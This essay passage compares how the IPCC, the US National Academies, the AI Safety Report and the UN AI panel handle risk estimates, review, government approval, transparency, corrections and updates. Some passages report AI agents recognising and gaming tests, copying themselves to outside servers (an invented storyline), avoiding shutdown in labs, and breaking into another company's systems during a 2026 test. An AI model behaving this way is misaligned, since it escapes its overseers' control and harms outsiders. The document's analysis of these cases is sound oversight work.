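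The criticism of the numbers is convincing, but governments still have to decide whether to act. A government that does nothing because it has no reliable probability is acting as if the probability were below its threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it is also a value judgement about which mistake is worse. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented under their essay, uncertainty about the risk should make them less confident of that claim too.

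The threshold formula shows when the disagreement between the two groups of forecasters matters:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | AI experts' median (3%) | Superforecasters' median (0.38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times | 5% | Below | Below |
| 99 times | 1% | Above | Below |
| 999 times | 0.1% | Above | Above |

The medians lead to opposite decisions only if a miss is between about 32 and 262 times as harmful as a false alarm. The harm from a miss is the expected loss that a particular measure would have prevented, which is usually much less than the loss from the whole catastrophe. A duty to report incidents would prevent only a small part of that loss, but its burden is so small that the ratio could still be very high. A ban on training larger models might prevent more, but it would also delay medicines and economic growth, so its ratio could easily fall between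 32 and 262.

This may be why the two sides recommend some similar measures. Casper and colleagues begin with process rules that impose little burden, while Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They still disagree over burdensome restrictions. A reliable probability would be most useful for deciding on these, but nobody has one. Casper and Kapoor both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so its even-handed description of the dilemma had to be acceptable to people on both sides.

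The formula also has a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor identify in cost-benefit reasoning generally. If someone counts all the people who might ever be born as victims of extinction, the harm from a miss becomes so large that the threshold falls almost to zero. Any guess above zero would then justify almost any measure. An assessment team can still report the tournament's results as evidence of how much informed people disagree, but it should explain that the numbers are based on judgement.

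### Four ways to report a rare danger

Teams have several techniques for describing a danger whose probability they can't calculate. The sentences in this table are invented examples of how an AI assessment might apply each one to loss of control:

| Technique | What the assessment might print |
|---|---|
| Storyline | "A company lets AI agents run most of its research. The agents learn to recognise tests, and staff discover only months later that they have copied themselves to outside servers." |
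| Structured expert judgement | "Twelve specialists gave a median probability of 2% by 2035. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.3% to 8%." |
| What the team can't exclude | "We can't exclude loss of control by 2030, because no test reliably shows how agents behave when unobserved." |
| What would change the assessment | "We would raise our estimate if agents evaded monitoring for weeks in ordinary use." |

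A storyline describes a chain of events without claiming to know how probable it is. Readers can question each step or try to prevent it. The Met Office, in *Past and future sea level rise*, advises coastal planners to consider the IPCC's storyline even though its probability is low or not well known. But a vivid story can seem more probable than it is, and a team could have written many others. Bengio and colleagues outline futures in which AI progress slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. To become storylines of risk, these futures would each have to continue to a particular harm and show where people could stop it.

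Structured expert judgement produces numerical estimates by combining specialists' judgements. In Roger Cooke's method, specialists first answer test questions with known answers, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used this method in 2019 with 22 ice specialists, and got a 90% range of 62 to 238 centimetres for sea-level rise if the world warmed by 5 °C by 2100. Ice specialists can at least be tested on measured ice loss. Questions about AI benchmarks are a poor test of whether someone can predict a catastrophe, so for AI the method is better suited to estimating individual steps towards one, such as when agents will be able to work unsupervised for a week.

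The easiest thing for a team to write is that it can't exclude an outcome, but this wording is also the easiest to misuse. It applies equally to a probability of one in a million and one of 40%. AI companies used similar wording in 2025 when they couldn't rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. Readers need to know how bad the outcome could be, under what conditions and by when, as in the IPCC's 2021 statement. They also need to know what test result would have ruled it out. If no result could have, readers learn more about the tests than about the models from the companies' statement.

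Listing the evidence that would change an assessment helps governments decide what to monitor. *A High-End Estimate of Sea Level Rise for Practitioners* (van de Wal, Nicholls and colleagues, 2022) identifies the timing of ice-shelf collapse as critical, so coastal planners who can't wait for certainty about 2100 can monitor the ice shelves. They can begin with cheap measures and agree in advance on the sea level at which they will take expensive ones.

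This works only if the warning signs appear in time and the tests can detect them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and its test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 2%. If the test catches only 20% of dangerous models because they can recognise it, a pass lowers the probability only to about 4%. A list for AI should therefore state how much each result would change the team's view. It should also include results that would make the team less worried, because otherwise new findings could only increase its concern.

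## Expert review and government approval

An assessment's authors make nearly every decision about it until the draft is finished. Outside experts then usually criticise the text, and in some bodies governments have to agree to it. The experts can catch mistakes that the authors have stopped noticing. Governments can make the text more useful to themselves and may later feel bound by it, but they also have interests in what it contains.

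### Two drafts and 78,007 comments

Under IPCC procedures revised in 2011, experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft of a volume. Governments receive this draft for information only. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to comment on a second draft, and each government sends one combined set of comments.

The scientists in charge of an IPCC volume must look for reviewers with a range of views and from different regions, but anyone can also register as a reviewer by declaring relevant expertise. This makes it hard for the IPCC to exclude critics, though its authors also have to deal with comments from people who have misunderstood the text or are campaigning against it.

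The authors answer each comment in writing, either changing the text or explaining why they won't. The procedures give a ministry's comment on a chapter no more weight than a doctoral student's.

Each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no part in writing it and check that every substantive comment receives "appropriate consideration". They advise the authors on contentious points and report in writing to the governments' session. If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. The lead authors stay responsible for the text, so review editors can object to a reply they find unconvincing but can't rewrite the paragraph.

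The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science drew 78,007 review comments. Experts sent 23,462 on the first draft, experts and governments sent 51,387 on the second, and governments sent about 3,000 on the final one. The volume had 234 authors, so this was about 333 comments per author. At ten minutes a comment, which leaves little time to rethink anything, each author would do about 56 hours of unpaid work.

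The number of comments is a poor measure of how well reviewers checked a report. Many comments concern wording, and reviewers may concentrate on the best-known chapters. The IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers stayed in the published report even though reviewers had questioned the passage.

### What the 2010 review changed

The glacier error was one of several embarrassments for the IPCC that winter. Someone had published emails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of a conflict of interest. Investigators found some of the criticisms unsubstantiated, according to Leclerc, but the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council to examine its procedures.

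The Council concluded in 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall, but that the IPCC's management had not kept up with the growing size of the task and the public scrutiny. Its main criticism of the review process was that authors had too many comments to answer. The fourth assessment drew about 90,000, and authors working to a deadline did not always consider them carefully.

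The Council proposed that review editors choose the most important issues for the authors to answer in full. Authors would reply briefly to other substantive comments and wouldn't have to reply to corrections of spelling or style. The Council also urged review editors to make full use of the authority they already had.

Governments adopted many of the recommendations, some of them within months:

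| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| An executive committee to act between sessions | Created one |
| A conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| Written comments from governments on the summary before they meet to approve it | Included in the 2011 procedures |
| Consistent terms for uncertainty | Issued new guidance in 2010 |
| Sorting reviewers' comments by importance | Not in the 2011 procedures |
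| Flags for sources without peer review | Not adopted |
| An elected executive director | Kept a Secretary as head of its staff |

The proposal to sort comments was good, because an author who has to answer hundreds of comments will be tempted to start with the easy ones. It would also have given review editors more power, since a comment they ranked as minor would get only a short reply.

### Anonymous reviewers in Washington

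The US National Academies choose the reviewers for each report, often a dozen or so for a major one. The authoring committee receives the comments without the reviewers' names and must answer each one in writing. The Academies don't release the report until independent monitors judge the answers adequate. The sponsor, often a federal agency, doesn't see the draft during this process and can't ask for changes.

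The Academies' published report names the reviewers, but their comments stay confidential. A young researcher can therefore tell a committee of senior professors that their main argument fails without worrying about her next grant application. Under the IPCC's system, she would have to sign the comment, and the IPCC would later publish it. The disadvantage of confidentiality is that outsiders can't see what the reviewers objected to or how the committee answered, so they have to trust the monitors.

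The monitors have more power than the IPCC's review editors because they can hold up a report. An AI assessment could combine this power with the IPCC's openness by publishing anonymous comments and the replies to them.

### How governments approve a summary

The IPCC's member governments "accept" a report's chapters as a whole, without discussing each line. To "approve" the summary for policymakers, their delegates and the authors go through it sentence by sentence in a session that usually lasts about a week.

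The leaders of the volume prepare the draft summary. In the session, staff project a sentence onto a screen and delegates propose changes. The authors explain whether each proposal fits the evidence in the chapters. If delegates can't agree, a smaller group looks for a compromise and brings it back. Since approval requires consensus, one government can hold up a sentence for hours, and delegates may end up dropping it.

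The approved summary must be consistent with the chapters. In practice, this lets authors resist a change that would make a sentence false. The procedures also allow authors to alter a chapter after acceptance when needed for consistency with the summary. They must list such changes in writing, but the rule still allows wording negotiated for the summary to change the scientific text.

Requiring the approved text to be consistent with the underlying chapter does little to prevent omissions. Suppose a draft says that emissions grew fastest in upper-middle-income countries. A delegation objects, and the delegates settle on "Emissions grew at different rates in different countries." The new sentence is true and consistent with the chapter, but it leaves out where emissions grew fastest.

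Authors can prepare for resistance they expect. The IPCC's volume on physical science, approved in September 2013, contained a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change*, a study of how carbon budgets entered the IPCC's reports, describes the budget as among the session's most controversial topics and reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, among others, opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. Critics also objected that a chart of carbon dioxide and temperature ignored the other greenhouse gases.

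The authors had gathered from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the subject, so they made sure they could back up every sentence in the chapter. The budget stayed in the summary. In this case, the prospect of hostile readers probably improved the text.

### The figures that disappeared in Berlin

The outcome was different in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the volume on reducing emissions. The draft contained figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's income groups and showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China.

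The grouping was sensitive because the UN climate treaty of 1992 divides countries differently. It gives heavier duties to a list of industrialised countries that excludes China and Brazil. Governments were negotiating a new agreement, due in Paris the following year, and some delegates feared that the figures would support a new division of duties. The session removed the figures and the related text from the summary, but they remained in the full report.

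David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who had helped write the volume, argued in *Science* that researchers can't analyse emissions without categorising countries, and that governments had removed useful information because of its diplomatic implications. Three other authors, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, replied in the same issue that the categories weren't neutral. They argued that the way data is presented can suggest who ought to act, so delegates had reason to question it and authors should have anticipated the problem.

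Robert Stavins, who coordinated the chapter on international cooperation, was angrier. He wrote in an open letter that governments had cut about three-quarters of his part of the summary because they would accept only text that made no government uncomfortable. Many delegates also represented their countries in the climate negotiations, which he considered a conflict of interest. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the volume, and his colleague Jan Minx defended the approval process as part of a working dialogue between scientists and governments.

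The two articles in *Science* conflict less than they seem to. Dubash and his co-authors are right that income groups direct attention to some countries and away from others. But a summary without any groups also favours the governments that would rather not appear in it. The summary could have shown emissions by income group, by region and by the treaty's list side by side, so that readers could see how the grouping changes the picture. It is unclear whether the delegates would have accepted that.

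### What approval does to the text

In 2016 Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of summaries from the IPCC's fifth assessment. They found that the text changed at several stages of revision, not only in the approval sessions. The summaries also tended to get longer during approval, as delegates asked for definitions, explanations and qualifications.

This makes Berlin look unusual. But losing a figure changes a word count about as much as losing an adjective, and a summary can grow longer while losing its most useful sentence. Comparing drafts also can't show what authors left out from the start because they expected an objection. Three of the study's four authors had helped run the IPCC's volume on impacts, so they knew the process well but were also judging their own work.

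Long sentences full of qualifications are hard to read. In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a former IPCC lead author describes three drafts going back and forth between scientists and governments, and suspects that authors avoid clear statements because such statements attract criticism. Scientists also write unclearly when governments are not involved, so the review process may explain only part of the problem.

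### Ownership and independence

The case for approval is that governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have agreed to. A minister who calls a finding alarmist has to explain why her own delegation approved it. The IPCC's findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's commitment to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and international courts have cited its reports, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a news report based on interviews with more than a dozen scientists, negotiators and observers. An unapproved report by the same scientists might have had less influence, although nobody can test this.

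Some of the edits delegates make during approval also make the summary more useful, because delegates know which terms have a different meaning in their countries' laws and which questions their ministries will ask.

The case against government approval is that governments shouldn't edit a report on a problem they helped cause and have to pay to solve. Tucker and colleagues call the line-by-line approval of the summary the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". Requiring consensus makes this worse because it gives the most reluctant government the most bargaining power. Approval also doesn't bind governments for long. The United States took part in approving the sixth assessment and in January 2026 announced its withdrawal from the IPCC.

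The Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School held a meeting of experts on AI and international relations. Drawing on that meeting, Carnegie (2024) concluded that including more stakeholders helps win political support around the world but makes a report slower and less clear, so no single institution can meet every demand. An AI assessment that needs to appear quickly may have to do without the kind of support that the IPCC gets from its member governments.

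On this record, government approval keeps individual sentences in the summary fairly accurate, since authors can point to the underlying chapter, but it does a poor job of keeping the summary complete. The chapters are the safeguard because they keep figures that governments delete from the summary, but this only helps readers who look beyond the summary.

### A timetable without agreement

Governments also control the outline and the timetable, and both have caused disputes in the seventh assessment. At a session in Hangzhou in early 2025, governments agreed on outlines for the main volumes. But the climate scientist Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, complained that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in the working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025).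 A term missing from an outline may still appear in the finished chapter, but the chapter's authors will have a weaker case for giving it space.

The countries did not agree on whether all three volumes should be ready before the UN climate conference in late 2028, where countries will review their progress towards the Paris goals. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China have asked for more time. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, said that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive", since scientists from poorer countries struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work.

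Before the next session, ministers from 35 countries, mostly European and small-island states, replied in a letter that separating UN climate policy from the IPCC's evidence would weaken international cooperation. They also criticised "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases", quoted in AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

That session, in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, was the sixth since 2024 to end without a timetable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions Ahead of Next Global* (2026). Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five other countries wanted the volumes on impacts and on reducing emissions to appear in 2029. The talks overran, which made it hard for small delegations to stay. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the session without a decision on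 the timetable or the budget. Governments have postponed the question until their next plenary, in Singapore in March 2027, according to news.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*.

The argument about inclusion has some force, because a scientist with a heavy teaching load can't review thousands of pages in eight weeks. But the group of Least Developed Countries, whose scientists would presumably benefit most from extra time, wants the reports ready for 2028. Zambia suggested meeting that date while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. A government that objects only to the burden on poorer countries could accept this, so one that rejects it probably has other reasons for wanting a later date.

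### Review of the AI assessments

Neither of the two AI bodies needs governments to approve its text, but they differ in how much outside criticism they invite before publication.

| Body | Who reviews the draft | Who checks the authors' replies | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Registered experts and governments | Review editors | Accept the chapters and approve the summary |
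| US National Academies | Anonymous experts | Independent monitors | Nothing before publication |
| AI Safety Report, 2026 | Experts, government nominees, companies and civil society | No separate reviewer named | Comment through their nominees |
| UN AI panel, preliminary report | No outside review described | – | Nothing in the text; they appoint the members |

Bengio and colleagues explain that, for the AI Safety Report, specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. A combined draft then went to the governments' nominees, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies can correct technical mistakes about their own models but can also press for milder wording.

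The writers considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate", which they judged themselves. The description of the process includes nobody like a review editor to check whether they had dismissed a good objection. Appointing two or three people to do this would improve the report a lot, perhaps senior advisers who had not commented on the chapter concerned.

### Who backed the 2026 report

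According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated technical advisers for the AI Safety Report. The nations include China, India, France, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. The common description "backed by 30 countries" can easily mislead, because the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, according to its disclaimer. Ministers from the United Kingdom and India went a little further and wrote forewords.

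The United States is missing from the list, although the 2025 edition named its Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It isn't clear whether the government objected to the content or wanted to leave another international project. The department did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

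The absence of the United States had little practical effect on the report. Under the IPCC's rules, a government that disliked the text could have blocked sentences in the summary, but here it could only withdraw its name. The drawback is that the governments that stayed are less committed to the report, because none of them has agreed to any particular finding. The absence of the United States still matters politically, since most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there.

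### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the UN AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with 74 of its 193 members abstaining or not voting. The United States voted against the appointment, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Governments had no formal role in the text after that vote. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether states filter what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes. The panel had full discretion over the content, which partly answers this question, but it remains unclear whether governments saw a draft or commented on it informally.

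The panel had three months to produce the report. Three editors at the United Nations University helped with drafting, and nine UN officials served as rapporteurs. The panel mentions no review by outside experts and describes the report as "a foundation for wider consultation with external experts". According to the United Nations, the panel's mandate already allowed it to consult such experts informally.

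The reference list contains errors that probably result from the lack of an outside check. More than ten works appear twice, and two consecutive entries on African languages in healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one entry must be wrong. Neither problem undermines a main finding, but a reviewer who tried to open the sources would have noticed them.

The panel did not have time for an IPCC-style review, whose two rounds normally take at least 14 weeks under IPCC rules, longer than the panel had for the whole report. But it could have sent each of its eight main findings to three outside specialists and given them ten days. The panel has more time for its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. Governments will use that report for a year, so it should get a proper review.

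Oweke notes that the shorter thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Lighter review makes sense for a quick account of new research. It is riskier when the panel judges a recent incident at a named company, as it did in September, because the facts may still be in dispute and a mistake could seriously harm the company.

### The Oxford proposal

Before governments settled on this design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended giving them a limited say over the text. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would review it.

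The council would need a two-thirds majority for each amendment to the experts' wording, and also to approve the report if it failed to reach consensus. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent. Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to the reservations countries can attach when they join a treaty.

With all 40 states voting, it would take 27 votes to amend the experts' text, so a single government couldn't remove a figure, as it can under the IPCC's consensus rule. The council would also be less likely to deadlock, because a few states couldn't hold up an annual report.

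Governments' power to amend the report is still a weakness. At the IPCC, authors can reject a change that contradicts the chapters. The proposal has no comparable rule, so 27 governments could replace a correct sentence with a false one over the objections of every expert. Fourteen governments could also block approval of the whole report.

A council that could add footnotes to the report but not amend or block it would avoid both problems. If the experts wrote that a certain safeguard often fails, and a government with a large AI industry disagreed, that government could give its reasons in a footnote under its name, and readers could compare the two views. But the government could not make the sentence vaguer, so it might feel less committed to the report than to a text it had negotiated.

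## Publishing the record, correcting errors and keeping up to date

Writing and reviewing an assessment produces a record of drafts, comments and replies, and each body decides how much of it to publish. Someone who has only the finished text can check its sources, but can't see what the authors changed, which objections they rejected or which studies they never considered. A transparent body therefore publishes material from this record along with the report, its authors' interests and the traceable accounts behind its findings. The table shows what four bodies make public.

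| Record | IPCC | US National Academies | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | After the report is complete | Confidential | None apparent | None apparent |
| Review comments and replies | Public, with reviewers' names | Only reviewers' names | Only reviewers' names | No outside review described |
| Search records | Not required | Vary by study | None apparent | None apparent |
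| Data and code | For many figures in the sixth assessment | Vary by study | Sources of charts | Sources of charts |
| Meeting records | Reports of government sessions, but not of authors' meetings | Short summaries of closed meetings | None apparent | Number of meetings |

The IPCC's archive proved its worth after the glacier error, when outsiders could look up how the authors had answered reviewers' doubts.

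The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until the report is complete, because the text can still change. In December 2012 a reviewer, Alec Rawls, posted a draft of the volume on physical science online. He claimed that the IPCC had admitted in one sentence that the sun played a much larger role in global warming. Steven Sherwood, one of the chapter's authors, replied that the chapter's conclusion was the opposite. Publishing drafts alongside the final report avoids most of this confusion, since readers can look up what happened to a disputed sentence.

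The National Academies disclose more about their meetings but less about how their reports are reviewed. In 1997 a federal court ruled that the law on open advisory committees applied to them, and Congress amended the law later that year. The amended law lets their committees deliberate in private, but they normally gather evidence from outsiders in open sessions. They must also publish a summary of each closed meeting and let the public see what outsiders submitted.

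Neither AI body publishes nearly this much of its record. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the secretariat of the AI Safety Report collated the advisory panel's comments, so publishing them would have taken little extra work, but the rules contain no provision for it. In July 2026 the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had menu entries for its report, members, timeline and resources, but none for drafts, comments or minutes. The UN published a transcript of the press conference where the panel presented its report, but that can't show how members reached their findings. Tucker and colleagues point out that climate scientists had to earn public trust through transparency.

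### The case for closed meetings

Publishing everything could make a panel's discussions worse. A member who thinks a colleague's evidence is weak may keep quiet if her employer or government will read the transcript. People also find it easier to change their minds when nobody has recorded what they said first.

The US Federal Reserve's experience provides some evidence on how publishing a record affects debate. In 1993 most members of the committee that sets interest rates learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat reported in 2018 that newer members conformed more, but also prepared better and brought more data. On balance, the newer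 members influenced the debate more than before.

A scientific panel faces a trade-off similar to that of a committee setting interest rates. It can keep its discussions closed and still publish who attended, which conclusions they considered, how many members supported each one and why, without attributing remarks to anyone. The argument for privacy is weaker for written comments on a draft, because reviewers have time to decide what they are willing to defend, and the panel can remove their names.

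### Evidence that has to stay secret

Some evidence has to stay out of a public report because a government has classified it, a company supplied it in confidence, or it describes how to cause serious harm. The British exemption for confidential and classified government matters doesn't mention company secrets or dangerous information. The principles also don't require authors to tell readers when they have withheld evidence.

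Assessors should treat a company's confidential information differently from instructions for causing harm, which are dangerous whoever publishes them. A company has good grounds to protect its customers' data, but it can also use confidentiality to hide a bad test result, so assessors should ask it to justify each restriction on publication.

In December 2011, the US advisory board on biosecurity considered two papers containing dangerous information about how bird flu could spread between mammals. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board made its reasons public, so scientists could argue with them. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board supported full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

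A public version can also mislead readers about how certain the classified findings are. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies published a paper on Iraq's weapons that drew on a classified estimate. The Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public paper left out caveats that were in the estimate, which made the agencies' judgements sound firmer than they were.

An assessment team can disclose a gap without revealing what is in it. For each finding that depends on withheld evidence, the team can describe the type of evidence, the reason for withholding it and the effect on the finding. An invented notice might read:

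"The chair decided to leave out the methods and detailed results of two tests because they could help someone cause harm. Two reviewers with no ties to the developer read the full results. Without these tests, our confidence in this finding would be low instead of medium. We will reconsider the decision in a year."

If nobody independent may examine the evidence, the team shouldn't base a finding on it. If a government forbids even a notice, the team should write the finding as if they had never seen the material, because readers couldn't discount it.

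Outside investigators can sometimes read a confidential record and publish what they find. On 25 July 2026 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called on OpenAI to release the traces (detailed logs) of the agents that had broken into his company's systems "so the entire research community can study what happened", according to The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026). Such logs can contain working methods of attack. In August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reviews of what had happened inside OpenAI's systems, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports. Readers have to trust the two organisations, but that is easier than trusting OpenAI alone.

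### How the IPCC corrects a mistake

The IPCC had no formal procedure for correcting its reports when the glacier error came to light. Its chair proposed one to governments in Busan in October 2010 (IPCC, 2010), and they adopted a protocol the following May. Anyone who suspects an error can email the secretariat. The IPCC's *Error Protocol* page lists what to include, such as the sender's name and country and the page and line in question.

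The IPCC (2011) limits the protocol to errors of fact or accuracy that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It excludes later research, new interpretations and differences of opinion. The protocol covers, for example, the statement in the volume with the glacier error that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26%, and another 29% is at risk of flooding from rivers. The protocol probably doesn't cover the decision to leave rapid ice loss out of the 2007 sea-level range, because that was a judgement.

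The secretariat forwards each claim to the current leaders of the working group concerned. They can close the case at this stage only if they all agree that it needs no action. Otherwise they consult the chapter's lead authors, and what happens next depends on the authors' answer:

- If the authors accept the error, staff correct a misprint directly. For anything more serious, the authors draft a correction and the working group's Bureau approves it. They can bring in outside experts if they lack the expertise.
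- If the authors deny the error, they explain why in writing. Two Bureau members and at least one other expert then examine the passage. If they find an error and the authors still disagree, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three independent experts.

If the dispute continues even then, the IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum", signed by the chair, which describes the claim and leaves it to be resolved in a later assessment. Governments, or an executive committee acting for them, must also approve any correction to the summary for policymakers, since governments approved the original wording. The IPCC posts agreed corrections on its websites, sometimes with a short explanation. The secretariat informs the person who reported the error (IPCC, 2024).

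Under this procedure, authors can respond to a complaint but can't dismiss it on their own. The process can be slow because, when authors deny an error, the deadlines for appointing the two expert groups and receiving their answers add up to eight months, and several other steps have no deadline. The IPCC also keeps its log of claims internal and doesn't have to publish the claims it rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats similar complaints alike. A public list of claims and their outcomes would solve this.

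Neither AI body appears to have an equivalent. The British principles contain nothing on correcting errors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field "requires a commitment to revision", but it doesn't seem to have set up a way to report mistakes. Such a system could start with the duplicate and mismatched references in the panel's preliminary report, which would be easy to fix.

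### How often to update

Later events can make a report outdated even if it was accurate on publication, and an error protocol doesn't address this. In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews in medicine and looked for new evidence important enough to justify an update. Such evidence had appeared within five and a half years for half of the reviews, within two years for 23%, and by the day of publication for 7%. Updating every finding on the same schedule would therefore be too late for some and unnecessary for others.

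Assessment bodies and researchers have tried several formats:

| Format | Interval | What it covers | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Six to seven years | Almost the whole field | Experts and governments |
| Annual climate indicators | One year | Selected measurements | Journal peer review |
| Living systematic review | Often a few months | One narrow question | Usually a journal's or review organisation's editors |
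| AI Safety Report's Key Updates | Two in 2025 | Selected developments | Included outside contributors |
| UN panel's thematic briefs | As issues arise | One issue | None described for the first brief |

Piers Forster and colleagues have published the climate indicators since 2023, using methods close to the IPCC's. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that people could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Forster's first update lowered this to 250 billion tonnes from the start of 2023. Emissions in those three years accounted for about 120 billion tonnes of the drop, and revised estimates accounted for the rest. Subtracting only the emissions from the IPCC's figure would have given 380 billion tonnes, about 50% higher than the new estimate.

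These updates are quick because the IPCC had already settled most of the methods and the same measurements are repeated each year. AI has few comparable series of measurements. METR's time horizons might serve as one, but the tasks used to estimate them are now too easy for the best models.

In a living systematic review, researchers repeat their search at short intervals, often monthly, and add new studies under the same protocol. This method suits questions that matter for decisions, are still uncertain and have more studies on the way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, such a review informed the World Health Organization's advice on drugs. The organisation advised against remdesivir for hospital patients in November 2020, then recommended it for some groups in 2022 after further trials.

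Testing data repeatedly as it accumulates raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a team tests all the data collected so far at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches. The chance that at least one test wrongly shows an effect is about 19%. The team can prevent this increase by setting a stricter threshold in advance, but it then needs stronger evidence before it announces a real effect.

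The AI Safety Report's Key Updates are less systematic. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), that they were needed because AI can change significantly within months or even weeks. That update appeared in October 2025, about nine months after the full report, and covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. The second, on safeguards, followed on 25 November. According to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), it found that 12 companies had published safety frameworks for their most advanced AI in 2025, but that outsiders struggled to verify these commitments.

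No Key Update appears to have come out between July and early December 2026. The UN panel had promised to update its preliminary report "progressively throughout the year". It published its first thematic brief on 21 September, but no second one seems to have followed by early December.

Publishing a report faster also doesn't guarantee that readers hear about it sooner. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard didn't cover the February edition of the AI Safety Report in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* until September, when it reported at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. In July the UN panel had already put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion, though the two figures may not count the same systems.

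### A report overtaken after ten days

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. The breach bears on several of the panel's statements:

| The panel's report | What the breach adds |
|---|---|
| Evidence is accumulating that AI agents violate instructions; in laboratories, AI systems have done so to avoid shutdown | A case that harmed another company, though not one of agents resisting shutdown |
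| "Novel risks may arise from interactions between multiple agents" | Agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and divided up tasks |
| Evaluators are moving to tests in which AI systems carry out tasks; these cost more to build | Such tests can also harm outsiders if the agents escape |
| Reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking | One company failed to contain its agents, under test conditions |

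The third row is the most important, because the panel had presented these tests as a response to the weaknesses of older ones and named only their cost as a drawback. The last row needs a caveat because OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual cyber restrictions for the test, which makes the breach weaker evidence about products in ordinary use. The breach has almost no bearing on the panel's findings about languages, unequal access or the concentration of AI development, so the panel had no reason to rewrite the whole report.

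It also had good reason to wait for the facts. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and disclosed its role two days later. Early press reports described two agents searching for the answers to their test. The reviews in August described hundreds of agents, and METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. A brief written in July could easily have got both the number of agents and their motive wrong.

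The panel published its brief quickly, two months after OpenAI's disclosure and about four weeks after the outside reviews, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders at the UN. But it issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the UN's press release doesn't mention any outside review of it. The release also prints one sentence of a panel member's quotation twice, a harmless error that suggests haste. Before publication, outside reviewers could have raised the critics' objection about shifting blame, and the panel could then have changed the text or explained its choice.

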